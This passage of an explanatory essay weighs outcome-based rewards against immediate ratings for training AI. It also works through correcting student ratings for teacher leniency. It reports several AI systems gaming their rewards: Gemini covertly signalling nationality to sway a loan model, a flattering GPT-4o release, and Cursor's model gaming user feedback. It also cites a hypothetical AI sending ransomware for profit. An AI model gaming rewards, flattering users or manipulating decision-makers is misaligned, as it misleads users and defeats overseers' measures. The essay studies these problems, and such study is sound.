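Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with the loan applications. They had a fixed model decide on the loan from Gemini's rewritten text and rewarded Gemini according to the result, instead of asking a judge to approve the text. Gemini again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though they trained it on one step at a time. It had learned to influence the fixed model, and a chatbot might learn to influence a simulated customer in much the same way.

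This weakens the case for hindsight less than it might seem, because the score in the shop measured what the customer wanted. A customer has no reason to complain if a chatbot's wording steers them to the cheapest television with the right features. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded using nationality, which the researchers had tried to forbid. Rewarding outcomes is most dangerous when the score has a flaw like this and the AI can exploit it by influencing whoever acts on its words.

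A company therefore has to decide whether it trusts the outcome measure or the judge's forecast more. For help with maths revision, an exam with new questions is probably more reliable than a judge's opinion of the tutoring. For an AI told to make money, having a judge approve each step may be safer, because the AI could make a profit in many ways that its owner would forbid. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that discovers it can earn money by sending ransomware.

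Later results could also be used to train the judge. A judge who approves of hints because they helped pupils in earlier trials is still forecasting, and the AI gets no reward from its own pupils' exam results. But if the AI in those trials had gamed the exams, the judge would learn to approve of gaming too.

### Correcting the ratings instead

A cheaper approach is to keep the immediate ratings and correct them for leniency. Suppose the link between teachers and their students' later results is

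Y = 0.1R − 0.4L + other factors

where Y is the later result, R is the teacher's rating and L is the teacher's leniency, all measured in standard deviations from the average. If two teachers are equally lenient, the one with the higher rating has slightly better later results. But suppose ratings and leniency also have a correlation of 0.6. A teacher rated one standard deviation above average is then typically 0.6 standard deviations more lenient, so the rating alone has a correlation with later results of

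0.1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.14

To correct the rating, the university subtracts the part that leniency predicts, which leaves R − 0.6L. This adjusted rating has a correlation with later results of

0.1 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.08

The adjusted rating now correlates positively with later results, as it did when Insler and colleagues compared teachers whom students had found equally difficult, but the correlation is very weak, at 0.08. Leniency alone has a correlation of −0.34 with later results, and the best combination of ratings and leniency reaches only 0.35. A university that could measure leniency this well would learn little more about later results from student ratings.

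The university can calculate the 0.6 without any later results, but it needs them to find out whether leniency does harm. If the −0.4 were +0.4, the original rating would have a correlation of 0.34 with later results, and the correction would reduce that correlation to 0.08. Estimating the −0.4 to within 0.1 would take about 530 later results if they were independent. Results from students who share a teacher aren't independent, so a university would need more, but still far fewer than it takes to train an AI directly on outcomes.

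AI developers already make corrections like this. Training can easily exploit a reward model that scores longer or shorter answers higher, so Han and colleagues made sure length had little effect on their model's scores. Even the version they trained hardest to earn hearts wrote answers only about 2% shorter than the original version did. But they hadn't corrected for cheerfulness or goodbyes, and both increased.

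They also tried to stop the reward model from penalising proper refusals by filtering its training examples with a small safety classifier. This made little difference, and they relied on a separate reward for safety instead.

### Experts and written standards

Better judges could also make immediate ratings more accurate. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes how the company worked with more than 90 doctors in over 30 countries to write criteria for judging long conversations. A doctor may know from medical trials what usually happens to people who follow a piece of advice, so the doctor's judgment can draw on other patients' later results without waiting for new ones. But a doctor who reads a conversation still doesn't know what that user did next.

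Experts also don't help if the company ignores them, as OpenAI did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The testers were experienced designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but a written rule has little effect unless the company trains the model to follow it or checks that it does.

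In May 2025 OpenAI announced changes to its release process that don't require waiting for later outcomes. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial with users looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

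However, testing whether a model follows a rule doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. In August 2025, OpenAI decided that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The rule seems sensible, but it relies on a prediction about what helps people. OpenAI could test that prediction by randomly giving some users questions and others a direct opinion, then asking both groups months later how they felt about their decision. People's later opinions can be wrong too, but they would show whether many came to regret the advice.

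### What developers have disclosed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It said it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

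In these statements, OpenAI doesn't define long-term satisfaction or explain how much weight it gets. It also doesn't make clear whether it rewards the model for return visits or only monitors them. A fall in return visits could warn the company that something had gone wrong, but rewarding the model for return visits could encourage flattery or dependence.

More is known about how OpenAI has used immediate ratings. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. The company used these choices to train GPT-4o, using a method it called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

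OpenAI has also studied effects that users' immediate choices don't capture. It worked with the MIT Media Lab to investigate how emotional use of ChatGPT affects wellbeing, and found that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence it. A company could use such findings to decide what its raters should look for, without making wellbeing itself the reward.

Han and colleagues at Meta list retention, engagement and trust as possible future training goals. Cursor has described how it already trains its coding model on users' responses, and how the model gamed that reward.
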